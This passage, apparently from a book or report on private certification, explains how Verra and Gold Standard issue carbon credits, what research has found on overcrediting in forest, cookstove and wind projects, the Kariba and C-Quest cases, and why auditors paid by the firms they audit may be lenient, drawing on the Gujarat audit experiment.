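The first test in Verra's *VCS Standard* is whether the law already requires the activity. In a high-income country, an activity that any law requires cannot earn credits. In other countries, only systematically enforced laws count, so a developer there can earn credits for doing what an unenforced law requires. Each type of project then has its own further test, and some types qualify automatically. Verra no longer registers most new wind, solar and hydropower plants that feed a public grid unless they are in one of the least developed countries, presumably because many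 such plants are now profitable without credits. The Chinese hydropower station that Levin and colleagues questioned would therefore not qualify by default today.

Additionality determines only whether a project should receive any credits, not how many. If the patrols in the forest example would never have started without carbon income, the project would be additional, but it would still receive 13 times too many credits.

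Leakage occurs when farmers who can no longer clear land inside the project clear land just outside it, or when a halt to logging in one forest raises the price of timber and encourages logging in another. Heilmayr and colleagues found such displacement around certified palm oil plantations. At validation, Verra lets forest developers assume a standard 15 percent deduction for leakage, though they must later calculate it from monitoring. In the example, the deduction would be 96,000 tonnes. The buffer would stay at 128,000 because Verra calculates it only on the change in stored carbon, and the project would receive 416,000 credits.

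Developers do not have to count leakage into other countries. For projects that reduce logging, Verra's standard discount is as high as 70 percent if the logging moves to another forest in the same country but zero if it moves abroad, though the effect on the climate may be the same. Gold Standard's *Requirements for Addressing Leakage in Methodologies* (2025) sets a general rule that projects must avoid or minimise leakage where they can and subtract whatever remains.

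Permanence means the carbon stays stored. Verra requires forest projects to last at least 40 years, although part of the CO2 from a flight stays in the air for centuries. It gives each project a risk rating, which determines how many credits go into a buffer account that all land projects share. If a forest burns, Verra cancels credits from the shared account, and buyers keep the credits they bought. This works like mutual insurance and fails if many forests burn at once or the ratings are too low. If the developer could have prevented the loss, it receives no further credits until it makes up the deficit. Verra is testing commercial insurance and dedicated funds as alternatives to the buffer.

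The buffer covers carbon that escapes after the project has earned credits for it. It does not correct for an inflated baseline, as in the example, where most of the carbon was never in danger.

### From methodology to retirement

Every project must follow a methodology, a detailed set of rules for one type of activity, such as protecting forest or burning off landfill gas. The rules cover how to construct the baseline, test for additionality and measure emissions. Outside companies used to propose many of Verra's methodologies, but Verra now leads most of this work. Gold Standard, a smaller programme, charges $30,000 to $40,000 to review a new methodology and waives the early certification fees for the first project that uses it. The methodology's author receives the waiver, so a company can help write the rules under which it earns credits.

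The developer writes a project description, which includes the baseline, and Verra publishes it for 30 days of comment. The developer also hires and pays an auditor, called a validation and verification body, which must be accredited and have Verra's approval. Verra (2026) gives each auditor a yearly scorecard and encourages developers to look at the results before choosing one. The auditor visits the site and judges whether the plan follows the rules and rests on reasonable assumptions. After this step, called validation, Verra can register the project.

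The developer does its own monitoring of the forest, with satellite images and measurements on the ground, and reports how much carbon the project saved. An auditor then verifies the report, checking what has happened rather than the forecast assessed at validation. The auditor can be the firm that validated the project, but a different firm must carry out the next verification. Forest projects cannot receive credits in advance for clearing they expect to prevent.

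The auditor can accept total errors of up to 1 percent of the reported reductions for large projects and 5 percent for others. In the example, the baseline is 600,000 tonnes too high, and even the 5 percent limit would allow an error of only 32,000 tonnes. But the auditor measures errors against the methodology, so a baseline can be too high without counting as an error if the developer has correctly applied a generous methodology.

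Verra's staff check the documents for completeness and may also check their accuracy, but this review does not replace the auditor's work (Verra, *VCS Program Guide*, 2025). If Verra is satisfied, it places the credits, each with its own serial number, in the developer's account on a public registry. The developer sells them to a company, either directly or through brokers. The final owner retires the credits, which permanently removes them from circulation.

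A company that has retired credits usually announces that it has compensated for some of its emissions. Verra certifies the tonnes of emissions reduced or removed, but it excludes such corporate claims from the scope of its programme, and nobody in the chain from methodology to registry checks them.

Mistakes are hard to undo once credits have been sold. Verra can make a developer replace excess credits if the developer's fraud, negligence or mistake caused a material error. It must generally act within six years of issue, or within 12 months of the next verification report if that is later. A developer that correctly applied an approved methodology has arguably made no mistake, even if the methodology produced far too many credits.

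### The founders

Voluntary programmes took much of this process from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. The mechanism's elected board had ten members, with seats reserved for the UN's regions, richer and poorer countries, and small island states. According to Lang and Messenger's *The Standards-Regulation Nexus* (2024), many voluntary programmes still start from the mechanism's methods.

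The same report describes evidence that the mechanism's projects systematically overstated their reductions, and criticises its board for lacking transparency, especially in the early years. Public control therefore did not solve the baseline problem. A new UN mechanism under the Paris Agreement is replacing the old one, but by April 2026 it had approved only one methodology, for burning off landfill gas, according to a Verra update to its users.

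WWF and other NGOs set up the Gold Standard in 2003 because they worried about the quality of the Clean Development Mechanism's projects. It first gave those projects an extra certification and later issued its own credits to voluntary buyers.

The Verified Carbon Standard came from business. Verra names its founders as the Climate Group, a non-profit that works with companies and governments on climate policy; the International Emissions Trading Association, whose members include many firms that trade carbon; and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, which also helped write the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. They published the first version in March 2006. A 19-member steering committee and seven working groups produced a fuller version in November 2007, and rules for forests and farmland followed a year later. One of the programme's stated aims is a "trusted and fungible" credit.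 Fungible credits are interchangeable, which suits traders.

On Abbott and Snidal's triangle, the Gold Standard began near the NGO corner and the Verified Carbon Standard near the firm corner, but their legal structures are now more alike. Gold Standard is a Swiss foundation, and Verra is a non-profit corporation registered in Washington, D.C. Each has a board and expert committees. Neither has voting members like the FSC's, so developers cannot outvote NGOs, and NGOs have no guaranteed share of power. Outsiders can comment on drafts, and Verra's latest rules, version 5, drew nearly 5,000 comments from about 200 respondents over three consultations. According to Verra's *VCS Program Details*, the previous rules remain in use alongside version 5 until July 2027.

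### Fees that grow with volume

Both programmes earn money from the projects they judge. The table shows the main charges from Verra (2026), as of July and before a revised schedule in September, and from Gold Standard's *Fee Schedule* (2025). It excludes the auditor's bill, which the developer pays separately.

| Step | Who does the work | Verra's charge | Gold Standard's charge |
|---|---|---|---|
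| Listing | Developer, then programme staff | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Validation and registration | Auditor, then programme staff | $3,750 | $2,500 |
| Verification | Auditor, then programme staff | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Issuance | Programme staff | $0.23 per tonne claimed | $0.25 per credit, or $0.15 plus 2% of the credits |
| Retirement | Owner of the credit | $0.02 per credit | $0.02 per credit |

The fixed fees are small next to the charge on issuance. Issuing 512,000 credits would bring Verra $117,760, or Gold Standard $128,000 under its cash option. With the correct baseline, the forest project would claim only 32,000 credits after the buffer, and Verra would receive $7,360. Under Gold Standard's other option, it takes 2 percent of the credits, so its income also depends on their market price. Both programmes now earn more when they issue more credits, although NGOs founded Gold Standard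 and business groups founded Verra.

Verra has removed one part of this conflict of interest. It used to charge for the credits it approved, so it lost income whenever its reviewers rejected some. It now charges for the tonnes the developer claims. If a developer claims 100,000 tonnes and the reviewers accept half, Verra still collects the full $23,000. The change also discourages developers from submitting careless claims. However, Verra still earns more when a methodology allows larger claims.

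Developers can also pay Verra up to $50,000 for a faster verification review (Carbon Pulse, *Verra offers fast-track carbon project verification approval for up to $50,000*, 2025). Verra says the fee pays for extra reviewers and does not delay other projects. It had accepted five such requests by April 2026.

### Why a high baseline suits buyer and seller

A higher baseline gives a carbon project more credits to sell, whereas a lenient forest auditor can certify wood that doesn't deserve the label but can't increase the amount of wood the forest produces. Suppose the forest project costs $1 million a year to run. It would break even at about $1.95 per credit with 512,000 credits, but would need $31.25 per credit with the 32,000 it would receive under the correct baseline. The higher baseline lets the developer earn more and the buyer offset its emissions for as little as a sixteenth of the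 price.

The extra warming harms people who have no part in the sale. Developers who choose cautious baselines are also at a disadvantage, because they have to compete at $31 with credits that cost $2.

A developer can overstate the baseline without lying. Forest loss varies by district and year, so a developer can often choose between several defensible comparisons, and has a reason to prefer the one with the most clearing. Verra tells developers to use conservative assumptions wherever they are uncertain, but no auditor can observe the baseline. Researchers can estimate it later by comparing the project with similar unprotected land, as they do for FSC forests, but their estimate also has a margin of error that a developer can dispute.

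Verra's chief executive, Mandy Rambharos, argued in April 2026 that the market's shift toward higher-quality credits proves buyers value integrity. But buyers can reward integrity only if they can tell good credits from bad ones, and researchers have found overcrediting in many projects that passed every step of the process.

Verra now requires most forest-protection projects to reassess their baselines every five years. The project in the example could still receive 2.56 million credits before anyone had to correct the assumed loss. Verra also supplies the data on expected deforestation to projects that use its newer method for unplanned clearing. It charges $10,000 plus 25 cents a hectare for the data, or $35,000 for the forest in the example. Developers who use this method have less freedom to choose a favourable comparison, but Verra still earns 23 cents on every tonne claimed.

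## Overcredited offsets and the attempt to repair the market

Several teams of researchers have compared forest-protection projects, known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), with similar unprotected forest to see how many of their credits were justified. Others have checked the credits issued to cookstove, wind farm and chemical plant projects. Most of the projects studied had received more credits than they had earned, often several times more.

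### Forest projects and similar land

In 2020 Thales West, an environmental geographer, and his colleagues examined projects in the Brazilian Amazon. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West et al., 2023) extended the work to 26 sites in six countries. The study used synthetic control, which builds a comparison area out of several unprotected ones. Suppose a blend of 60 percent of one area and 40 percent of another lost forest at the same pace as the project area before the project began. The blend's later losses then provide an estimate of what the project area would have lost without the project. Most of the 26 projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. About 94 percent of the credits did not represent real reductions, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed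 carbon cuts, study finds* (2023).

*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, compared small patches of forest in 40 projects with similar patches elsewhere and found 47 percent less deforestation inside the projects over the first five years. But the reduction was small in absolute terms, and even a large percentage cut justifies few credits where little forest was being lost.

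*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams et al., 2026) combines six evaluations of 44 projects. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson et al., 2026) improves on the earlier matching study and compares the results of 23 projects with the projects' own claims. The table also includes figures for the older studies from a review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke et al., 2024).

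| Evaluation | Projects compared with their claims | Share of the claimed reduction that was real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2020 and 2023 combined | 32 | 8 |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, first study | 35 | 42 |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2026 | 23 | 26 |
| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | 44 | 9 |

The totals differ partly because a few very large projects dominate them. Swinfield and colleagues found that the 44 projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The average project had claimed about four times as much, and the combined ratio also fell to about four when they left out the nine biggest issuers. In the 2026 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, two of the 23 projects accounted for about half of the claimed reduction.

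According to Swinfield and colleagues, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, although the evidence was statistically significant for only 12. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had received fewer credits than they deserved. This record might satisfy a donor who wanted to support forest conservation, but it would not satisfy an airline that used the credits to offset its emissions, because most of those emissions had no matching reduction.

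### The press investigation and the industry's objections

The dispute became public in January 2023, when The Guardian and several other news outlets used an early version of the second West study to report that many carbon offsets were "worthless". According to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, Verra disputed the description and questioned the study's methods but accepted that its rules could improve. Verra's long-serving chief executive stepped down that May. The controversy contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value of the voluntary carbon market in 2023, and the market shrank again in 2024.

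Critics in the industry have argued that the independent evaluations contradict one another, which is a fair criticism of the results for single projects. Probst and colleagues compared the two teams' estimates for 26 projects that both had examined and found only a moderate correlation of 0.4. Across those projects, one team concluded that 10.5 percent of the credits were real and the other 18.5 percent. A developer could reasonably dispute the figure for its own project, but both teams found far fewer real credits overall than the registry lists.

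Critics also argued that the global forest maps researchers mostly use miss some deforestation, while projects pay for maps designed for their own area. Swinfield and colleagues tested this inside 36 projects. The global map they used showed more clearing than the projects' own maps, with a median of 0.26 percent a year compared with 0.17. The difference was no longer significant under a narrower definition of deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues could not repeat the test in the reference areas, the land that projects had used to predict deforestation, because project documents rarely report losses there.

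The hardest objection to answer is that matching misses local pressures absent from global datasets, such as a land dispute or a planned farm. If projects chose threatened places, the comparison land would face less pressure than the project land, and the evaluations would understate what the projects achieved. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to change their results. The strongest factor they could measure was travel time to the nearest town, which affects both where people clear forest and where projects start.

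Five of the 23 projects had avoided at least as much deforestation as they claimed. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would justify the claims of five more. One twice as strong would bring the total to 15 projects, and one three times as strong to 17. The objection could therefore justify the claims of many projects, but only with a factor that nobody has identified. Conservation projects also tend to be in remote places that few people would have cleared, which is evidence against the objection.

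These studies are not fully independent of one another. West and Guizar-Coutiño are both among Swinfield's co-authors, and three of the six evaluations rely on the same satellite dataset. One of the six also uses a method that members of the team developed and now recommend for issuing credits. Still, the studies chose comparison land in several different ways, and none came close to confirming the projects' totals.

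### How the baselines went wrong

Under Verra's older forest methodologies, a developer chose a reference area, measured past clearing there and used a model to predict clearing in the project area. One project in Peru used land just outside its boundary as the reference area. That land took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 hours for the project area, and was 78 percent forested, compared with 95 percent. Loggers and farmers could reach it much more easily, so it was likely to lose more forest.

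Swinfield and colleagues found the same bias in the 17 projects that had published maps of their reference areas. They attribute about 57 percent of the overcrediting to the choice of reference area and about 78 percent to the models. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the projects' own maps probably recorded too little clearing in the reference areas, which reduced the overcrediting. The sample is small, so the split is approximate.

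Developers could also choose between methodologies. For most projects, a different approved methodology or different settings in the same one would have produced a more credible baseline.

### Verra's new forest methodology

Verra published a replacement, VM0048, in November 2023. Under it, developers no longer choose the reference area. Data providers with no financial stake in the number of credits measure average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province, over five or six years, and each project's baseline is based on that rate. Swinfield and colleagues consider both changes substantial improvements.

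VM0048 still uses past deforestation to predict future deforestation. For example, a province might lose 1 percent of its forest a year before a 100,000-hectare project begins, and then falling beef prices might halve clearing everywhere. A project that achieved nothing would lose 0.5 percent a year, like the rest of the province, but its baseline would still be 1 percent. It would earn credits for the 500 hectares a year saved by lower beef prices. At 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, that is 200,000 tonnes a year before deductions. If beef prices rose instead, the project would receive too few credits.

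Errors in predicted deforestation would roughly cancel out if projects joined at random, but not if developers tended to join where they expected clearing to slow. Observed deforestation in jurisdictions without projects has differed from predictions of this kind by as much as 100 percent. VM0048 also uses a model to divide the expected clearing among individual projects, and modelling was the larger source of error in the older methodologies.

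Swinfield and colleagues would instead issue credits only after comparing a project with similar land over the same years. Some newer methodologies for tree planting and changes in logging already work this way. This approach need not delay payment, because Verra already waits for monitoring results before issuing forest credits. But developers could not forecast their income as easily, and differences between evaluations of the same project would lead to disputes over money. Buyers could reduce the risk by spreading purchases over several projects, and programmes could issue fewer credits where estimates are uncertain.

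### Kariba

A better methodology does nothing about credits that Verra has already issued. Carbon Green Investments developed the Kariba project in northern Zimbabwe, and South Pole, a Swiss carbon trading company, handled the carbon accounting and helped sell the credits. Verra suspended the project in October 2023 after The New Yorker published serious allegations about it. In September 2025, Verra completed a review that found Kariba had received 15,220,520 too many credits because deforestation in the reference area had been well below the prediction.

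Kariba used a methodology called VM0009, which did not require the reference area to face pressures similar to the project's. South Pole maintains that it applied VM0009 correctly and that Verra's review confirmed this. The developer's side also points out that Verra had approved the project's results five times, according to NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*. Verra was now asking the developer to compensate for excess credits that Verra's approved rules and checks had allowed.

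Under VM0009, when clearing turns out lower than predicted, a project receives fewer credits later to make up for the earlier excess. This correction works only while a project stays in the registry, and the project here withdrew in 2024, so there were no later credits to reduce. Bonsucro faced a similar problem when Mitr Phol left with a complaint pending.

*Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, a critique by the American climate research group CarbonPlan, reports that buyers had already used 10.3 million of the excess credits to make environmental claims. Another 4.9 million were still active on Verra's registry. Verra invited their owners to cancel them voluntarily, and South Pole gave up 2.5 million. Verra asked the developer, Carbon Green Investments, to compensate for the 10.3 million already used. If it does not, the buyers' claims will rest on reductions that never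 happened.

The size of the excess is in dispute. South Pole privately estimated 27 million surplus credits, a figure that later leaked, and Verra did not share its own calculation even with the developer, according to *The Kariba REDD project reveals a "deep structural flaw"* in reddmonitor, a newsletter critical of forest offsets. Verra says it will keep monitoring deforestation at Kariba and cancel more credits from the shared buffer if losses exceed what the project contributed.

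The local people whose farming the project was meant to change received the smallest share of the profits. Transparency International reports that South Pole said it kept 25 percent, but that documents put its share at 42 percent. The Zimbabwean partner took 30 percent, and communities received 28 percent.

### Stoves, wind farms and industrial gases

The problem extends beyond forests. Probst and colleagues searched for rigorous studies of every large type of carbon project. Their main measure is the share of issued credits that corresponded to real reductions.

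| Project type | Real reductions (% of credits) | Who issued the credits |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68 | Kyoto Protocol mechanisms |
| Preventing deforestation | 25 | Verra |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16 | Kyoto Protocol mechanisms |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11 | Mainly Gold Standard, Verra and the Clean Development Mechanism |
| Wind power in China | None detected | Clean Development Mechanism |
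| Changes in logging in the United States | None detected | Projects under California's state rules |

The projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. The researchers estimate that 812 million of them represented no real reduction in emissions. They put the share that did at less than 16 percent, though their rounded totals work out to slightly more.

This figure has several limitations. *Cooking the climate books* (2024), a response by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, stressed that the review covered 65 studies and 2,346 projects. But 51 of the studies examined similar activities that had earned no credits, and served only as background. About 84 percent of the 2,346 projects were wind farms in China and India, and the total counts a project twice if two studies evaluated it. The estimate also sets the real share at zero wherever a study found no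 statistically significant effect, though there may have been a small one. Other choices make the projects look better. The forest figure, for example, uses the developers' own estimates of carbon per hectare, which one study found to be 23 to 30 percent above published values.

Several of the weakest results come from programmes under public control. China's wind farms earned credits under the Kyoto Protocol, but the study behind the estimate found no sign that they were less profitable than wind farms built without credits. In India, another study found that about half of the credited wind farms looked like better investments than others built without credits. Wind farms earn so much more from electricity than from credits that the credits rarely decide whether they are built.

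California's rules set the baseline for many logging projects at the average amount of carbon stored in forests of the same type in the region. Owners who had logged lightly for decades already stored more than the average, so they could earn credits without changing anything. In a study of 90 projects, investment companies that owned timberland logged less, but other owners logged more, and the overall effect was close to zero.

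Developers of cookstove projects give households a stove that burns less wood, then claim credits for the wood saved. In a trial in India, researchers randomly chose 96 of 187 households to receive a stove. Those households used no less wood than the others, and 40 percent kept using their old stove alongside the new one. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the claims of 51 projects and found that only about 11 percent of the credited reductions were real. Most methodologies rely on occasional surveys, in which people may tell the interviewer what the developer hopes to hear. A Gold Standard methodology that meters the fuel or the stove directly carried the lowest risk of overcrediting.

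### C-Quest Capital

American prosecutors allege that managers at C-Quest Capital, which sold credits from cookstoves in Africa and South-East Asia, falsified surveys. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*), surveys of four projects in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed only about half the expected savings. Kenneth Newcombe, the chief executive, called the result a disaster. Tridip Goswami, the head of carbon accounting, allegedly replied that the only option left was to "revise" the survey. Prosecutors also allege that the managers had an outsider fill in false forms, and that staff repaired broken stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working.

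In October 2024, prosecutors charged Newcombe and Goswami with wire fraud, commodities fraud and conspiracy, and Newcombe also with securities fraud. Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to three conspiracy counts and is cooperating. Prosecutors did not charge the company, because it had reported the misconduct itself and agreed to cancel the excess credits. The law firm Bracewell (2024) noted reports that Newcombe denied the charges and was dying of cancer. The commodities regulator, the CFTC (2024), filed a civil case that also accuses Newcombe of misleading auditors.

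C-Quest filed for liquidation in February 2025 (Archer, 2025, *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7*). That August, the judge declined a government request to speed up the criminal case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, 2025, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*). As of August 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Newcombe* listed no trial or verdict, but it also omits the August 2025 decision, so it may be incomplete.

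The case was awkward for Verra because Newcombe had sat on its board until the end of 2023. Verra suspended 27 C-Quest projects and pointed to reforms it had begun before it learned of the allegations, including a review of its conflict-of-interest policy and a new post to supervise auditors' performance. Verra says it later reviewed 22 of the projects, found 5,004,915 excess credits and cancelled them at C-Quest's request.

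Verra recovered these credits more easily than Kariba's because the company had admitted the problem and agreed to cancel them. But Verra measured the excess against its own methodology. If Gill-Wiehl and colleagues are right about cookstove methodologies, many of the credits Verra left in place also overstate the emissions savings, although nobody lied to obtain them.

### A standard for standards

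Buyers who had followed these cases could no longer assume that a credit was sound just because a crediting programme had issued it. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), set up in 2021, gives them a further check. It assesses crediting programmes, much as an accreditation body assesses auditors, but does not issue credits or inspect projects itself.

Its test is a set of ten Core Carbon Principles. Four cover a programme's governance, its registry, the information it publishes and its use of independent auditors. Four require that reductions be additional, lasting, soundly measured and counted only once. The other two require social and environmental safeguards and compatibility with a move to net zero emissions.

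ICVCM assesses a programme's methodologies after the programme as a whole has qualified, and a credit can carry the label only if both have passed. Programme approval alone would be a weak safeguard, because a programme such as Verra could have good governance and a reliable registry while some of its methodologies still produced nine credits for each real tonne.

In August 2024, ICVCM rejected eight renewable-energy methodologies because their tests for additionality were too weak. This was its most consequential refusal, affecting about 236 million unused credits, nearly a third of the market. The evidence on wind power in China and India supports the decision. ICVCM approved VM0048 and two other forest methodologies that November, and in September 2026 it approved Version 5 of Verra's overall rules.

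Owners of the rejected credits can still sell them without the label to any buyer who does not ask for it. Like the FSC, ICVCM therefore depends on buyers to ask for its label, though carbon buyers have less reason to pay for quality.

ICVCM's approval of VM0048 is open to criticism because Swinfield and colleagues found that predicted baselines had caused much of the earlier overcrediting and that VM0048 still uses them. ICVCM judges whether a methodology's rules are sound. It does not check afterwards how much forest the labelled projects saved, so it can correctly label a credit that later turns out to represent no forest saved. Expert reviewers had also approved the older forest methodologies before researchers tested their results.

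### Better credits or better labels

Some changes since 2023 go beyond labelling. Developers who use VM0048 can no longer pick their own reference area, and a large block of renewable-energy credits cannot carry ICVCM's label. Verra has become more willing to cancel credits. According to reddmonitor's *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China*, Verra cancelled about 4.42 million credits from four tree-planting projects in China after it could not confirm that the authorities had approved them, and it began reviewing 45 more projects.

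These corrections are small compared with the problem. The excess that Verra identified at Kariba and C-Quest, together with the Chinese credits, comes to about 24.6 million credits, less than 2 percent of the roughly 1.3 billion it has issued. In each case Verra acted on particular allegations or breaches, and it has not recalculated the credits of every project that used the older forest methodologies, where the researchers found the largest excess.

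Verra's chief executive welcomes the shift toward higher-quality credits, but it may only show that buyers value a label, unless the projects behind the labelled credits also perform better when researchers compare them with matched land. Studies of forest projects so far cover the older methodologies, so they cannot settle how VM0048 performs. Researchers will need several years of data on forest clearing from projects that use it.

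Price is also a poor guide until then. Buying $5 credits from a group of projects that overclaimed by a factor of 10.7 costs $53.50 for each tonne actually avoided. A $20 credit under stricter rules would be the better purchase if more than about 37 percent of its claimed reduction were real. Swinfield and colleagues expect accurate counting to produce far fewer credits at higher prices. A company that has budgeted for $5 offsets would then have to spend much more or claim much less.

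## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

The overcredited carbon projects had all passed audits by firms that their developers chose and paid. Forest owners and palm oil growers hire their auditors the same way. An auditor can lose a client by being strict, so it has reason to be lenient if that loss outweighs the risk of getting caught.

### When leniency pays

An auditor has a financial reason to be lenient when:

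added chance of losing the client × fees at stake > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a client pays 50,000 a year and would normally stay for ten years, so its business is worth 500,000. If a strict report makes the auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, strictness costs the auditor 200,000 on average. If the standard-setter detects only 2 percent of lenient audits, the penalty must exceed 10 million, or 200 years of this client's fees, to make leniency unprofitable.

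This calculation ignores interest and the auditor's honesty, and many auditors would refuse to sign a false report at any price. It also ignores other clients, who may avoid a firm known for strictness. Still, it shows how weak an ordinary sanction can be. If the auditor earns 2 million a year from all its forest projects, a one-year suspension from that work would cost it a fifth of the penalty needed.

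Auditors may also be lenient without intending to be. In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast interview from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese describe laboratory experiments on this. People who merely imagined working for the seller in a made-up deal leaned toward the seller's side, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In another experiment, financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a panel. Researchers hoped this would make them more careful, but it made the bias worse. Heavier penalties may do little to reduce this bias, because the auditor believes the report is fair.

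### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on client-paid audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In the 1990s, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the state's high court ordered polluting plants to have private firms audit them every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who sampled its pollution on three visits a year and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

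Competition had pushed the price of an audit below its cost. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, report that plants paid an average of 23,049 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors could most easily make up the difference by skipping some of the samples. Their reports showed a large share of plants polluting just below the level that would attract the regulator's attention.

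Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The test covered all 473 plants subject to audit in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery placed about half in the new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Teams from local engineering colleges did back-checks, visiting a plant unannounced soon after the auditor to take the same samples. Auditors knew that each visit had a 20 percent chance of a back-check. In the second year they could also earn a bonus for accuracy. The regulator could not use the back-checks to punish plants, so they served mainly to keep the auditors honest.

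Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to submit a false reading, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study. The plants also cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 percent, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest sanctions, such as cutting off utilities, for plants polluting at five or ten times the legal limit, which had the most to fear from an accurate report.

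A lottery decided which plants entered the new system, so the result avoids the self-selection that weakens most studies of certification. But the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment, the checking and the bonus together, so the effect of each is unknown. The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator that read them could shut a factory, whereas a private standard-setter can withdraw a certificate but cannot do that.

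### What carbon auditors missed

Giles and Coglianese started with 95 Verra projects that Verra itself or published research had already identified as seriously overcredited. The projects protected forests, distributed cookstoves or changed how farmers grew rice. They had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 firms on Verra's approved list had carried out at least one. REDD-Monitor reprints these figures in *Caveat emptor*.

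Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the projects make up less than 4 percent of those Verra has validated and that four firms did most of the flawed validations. It also argues that auditors should not take the blame for alleged fraud by a client such as C-Quest Capital. Giles and Coglianese reply that they used the sample to find out whether a few careless firms were behind the scandals, not to represent the whole market.

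Their count makes that explanation unlikely, but it does not prove that client payment caused the errors. A large firm that audits hundreds of projects will probably approve a bad one, however careful it is. A proper test would compare these auditors with auditors the developers did not choose, but developers choose the auditors in all the major carbon programmes. The Gujarat experiment made that comparison, though in a different field.

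Auditors also dispute what their job is. The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents them, says they assess whether a project follows its methodology, while the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". This defence is reasonable where the methodology was generous. Four auditing firms signed off on Kariba, for example, but an entirely independent auditor might have done the same under its methodology. Benedict Probst, who led the review of carbon projects described earlier, told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that fixing the audits would often leave flawed methodologies in place.

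The defence does not cover 37 Chinese rice projects that claimed to cut methane by changing how farmers managed water in their fields. They were the only projects Verra had registered under one methodology, and all had passed an audit. Verra rejected all 37 in August 2024, after a review that included satellite data. The review found that developers had overstated the area cultivated, had not properly shown additionality and lacked evidence for the baseline and new practices they described. Twenty-five of the projects had already issued 4.56 million credits. In January 2025, Verra was still waiting for compensation for about 4 million of them.

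Verra gave the four auditing firms involved 15 days to show how they would prevent a repeat. It found their explanations inadequate and in March 2025 suspended them from auditing forest and farmland projects. According to Verra (2025), the suspension applied worldwide for three firms but only in China for the fourth, TÜV Nord Cert. Developers who had hired them had to find new auditors, although Verra later resumed its review of some affected projects.

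Public programmes have suspended auditors too. The board of the Clean Development Mechanism accredited the programme's auditors. It suspended two of the largest, DNV in 2008 and SGS in 2009, and reinstated both within months.

### A timber company in Romania

The best-known case in forestry involves Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian company with large sawmills in Romania. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, released undercover footage in which the company's managers appeared willing to buy illegally logged wood. WWF complained to the FSC, which cut ties with the company in February 2017. Schweighofer denied knowingly buying illegal timber.

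The company held FSC chain-of-custody certificates throughout this period, so auditors regularly inspected its records, but the problem came to light only when campaigners used hidden cameras. The audits missed it partly because they covered only the wood that the company handled under the FSC's rules, whereas the FSC ended the relationship under a separate policy on companies' wider conduct. An auditor who checks invoices is also unlikely to catch a supplier whose documents are false.

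Newsom and Hewitt found that forest auditors often demand substantial changes. Landowners may tolerate these demands because they can usually meet them and keep their certificates. But a carbon auditor who rejects a project's baseline may wipe out most of the client's income, and Giles thinks this would probably put the auditing firm out of business because no developer would hire it again.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

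Defenders of client payment can reply that auditors sell credibility, so a firm that approves bad projects will eventually lose the reputation its clients pay for. The Gujarat study could test this directly because the researchers took their own samples at plants that had hired their own auditors, which let them measure the accuracy of 17 auditing firms.

The market had not driven out inaccurate auditors. Fifteen of the 17 auditors reported less pollution on average than the researchers found, and for seven of them the gap was statistically significant. The typical understatement was large enough to make many plants that broke the limits look compliant.

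A few accurate firms had survived, however, and Duflo and colleagues looked at why. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms the difference could be chance. Its clients were also about 22 percent less likely to suffer a costly penalty such as a closure order. This link was statistically stronger, and it held after the researchers allowed for each plant's pollution before the study. They argue that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they could be trusted, while dirtier plants chose lenient ones.

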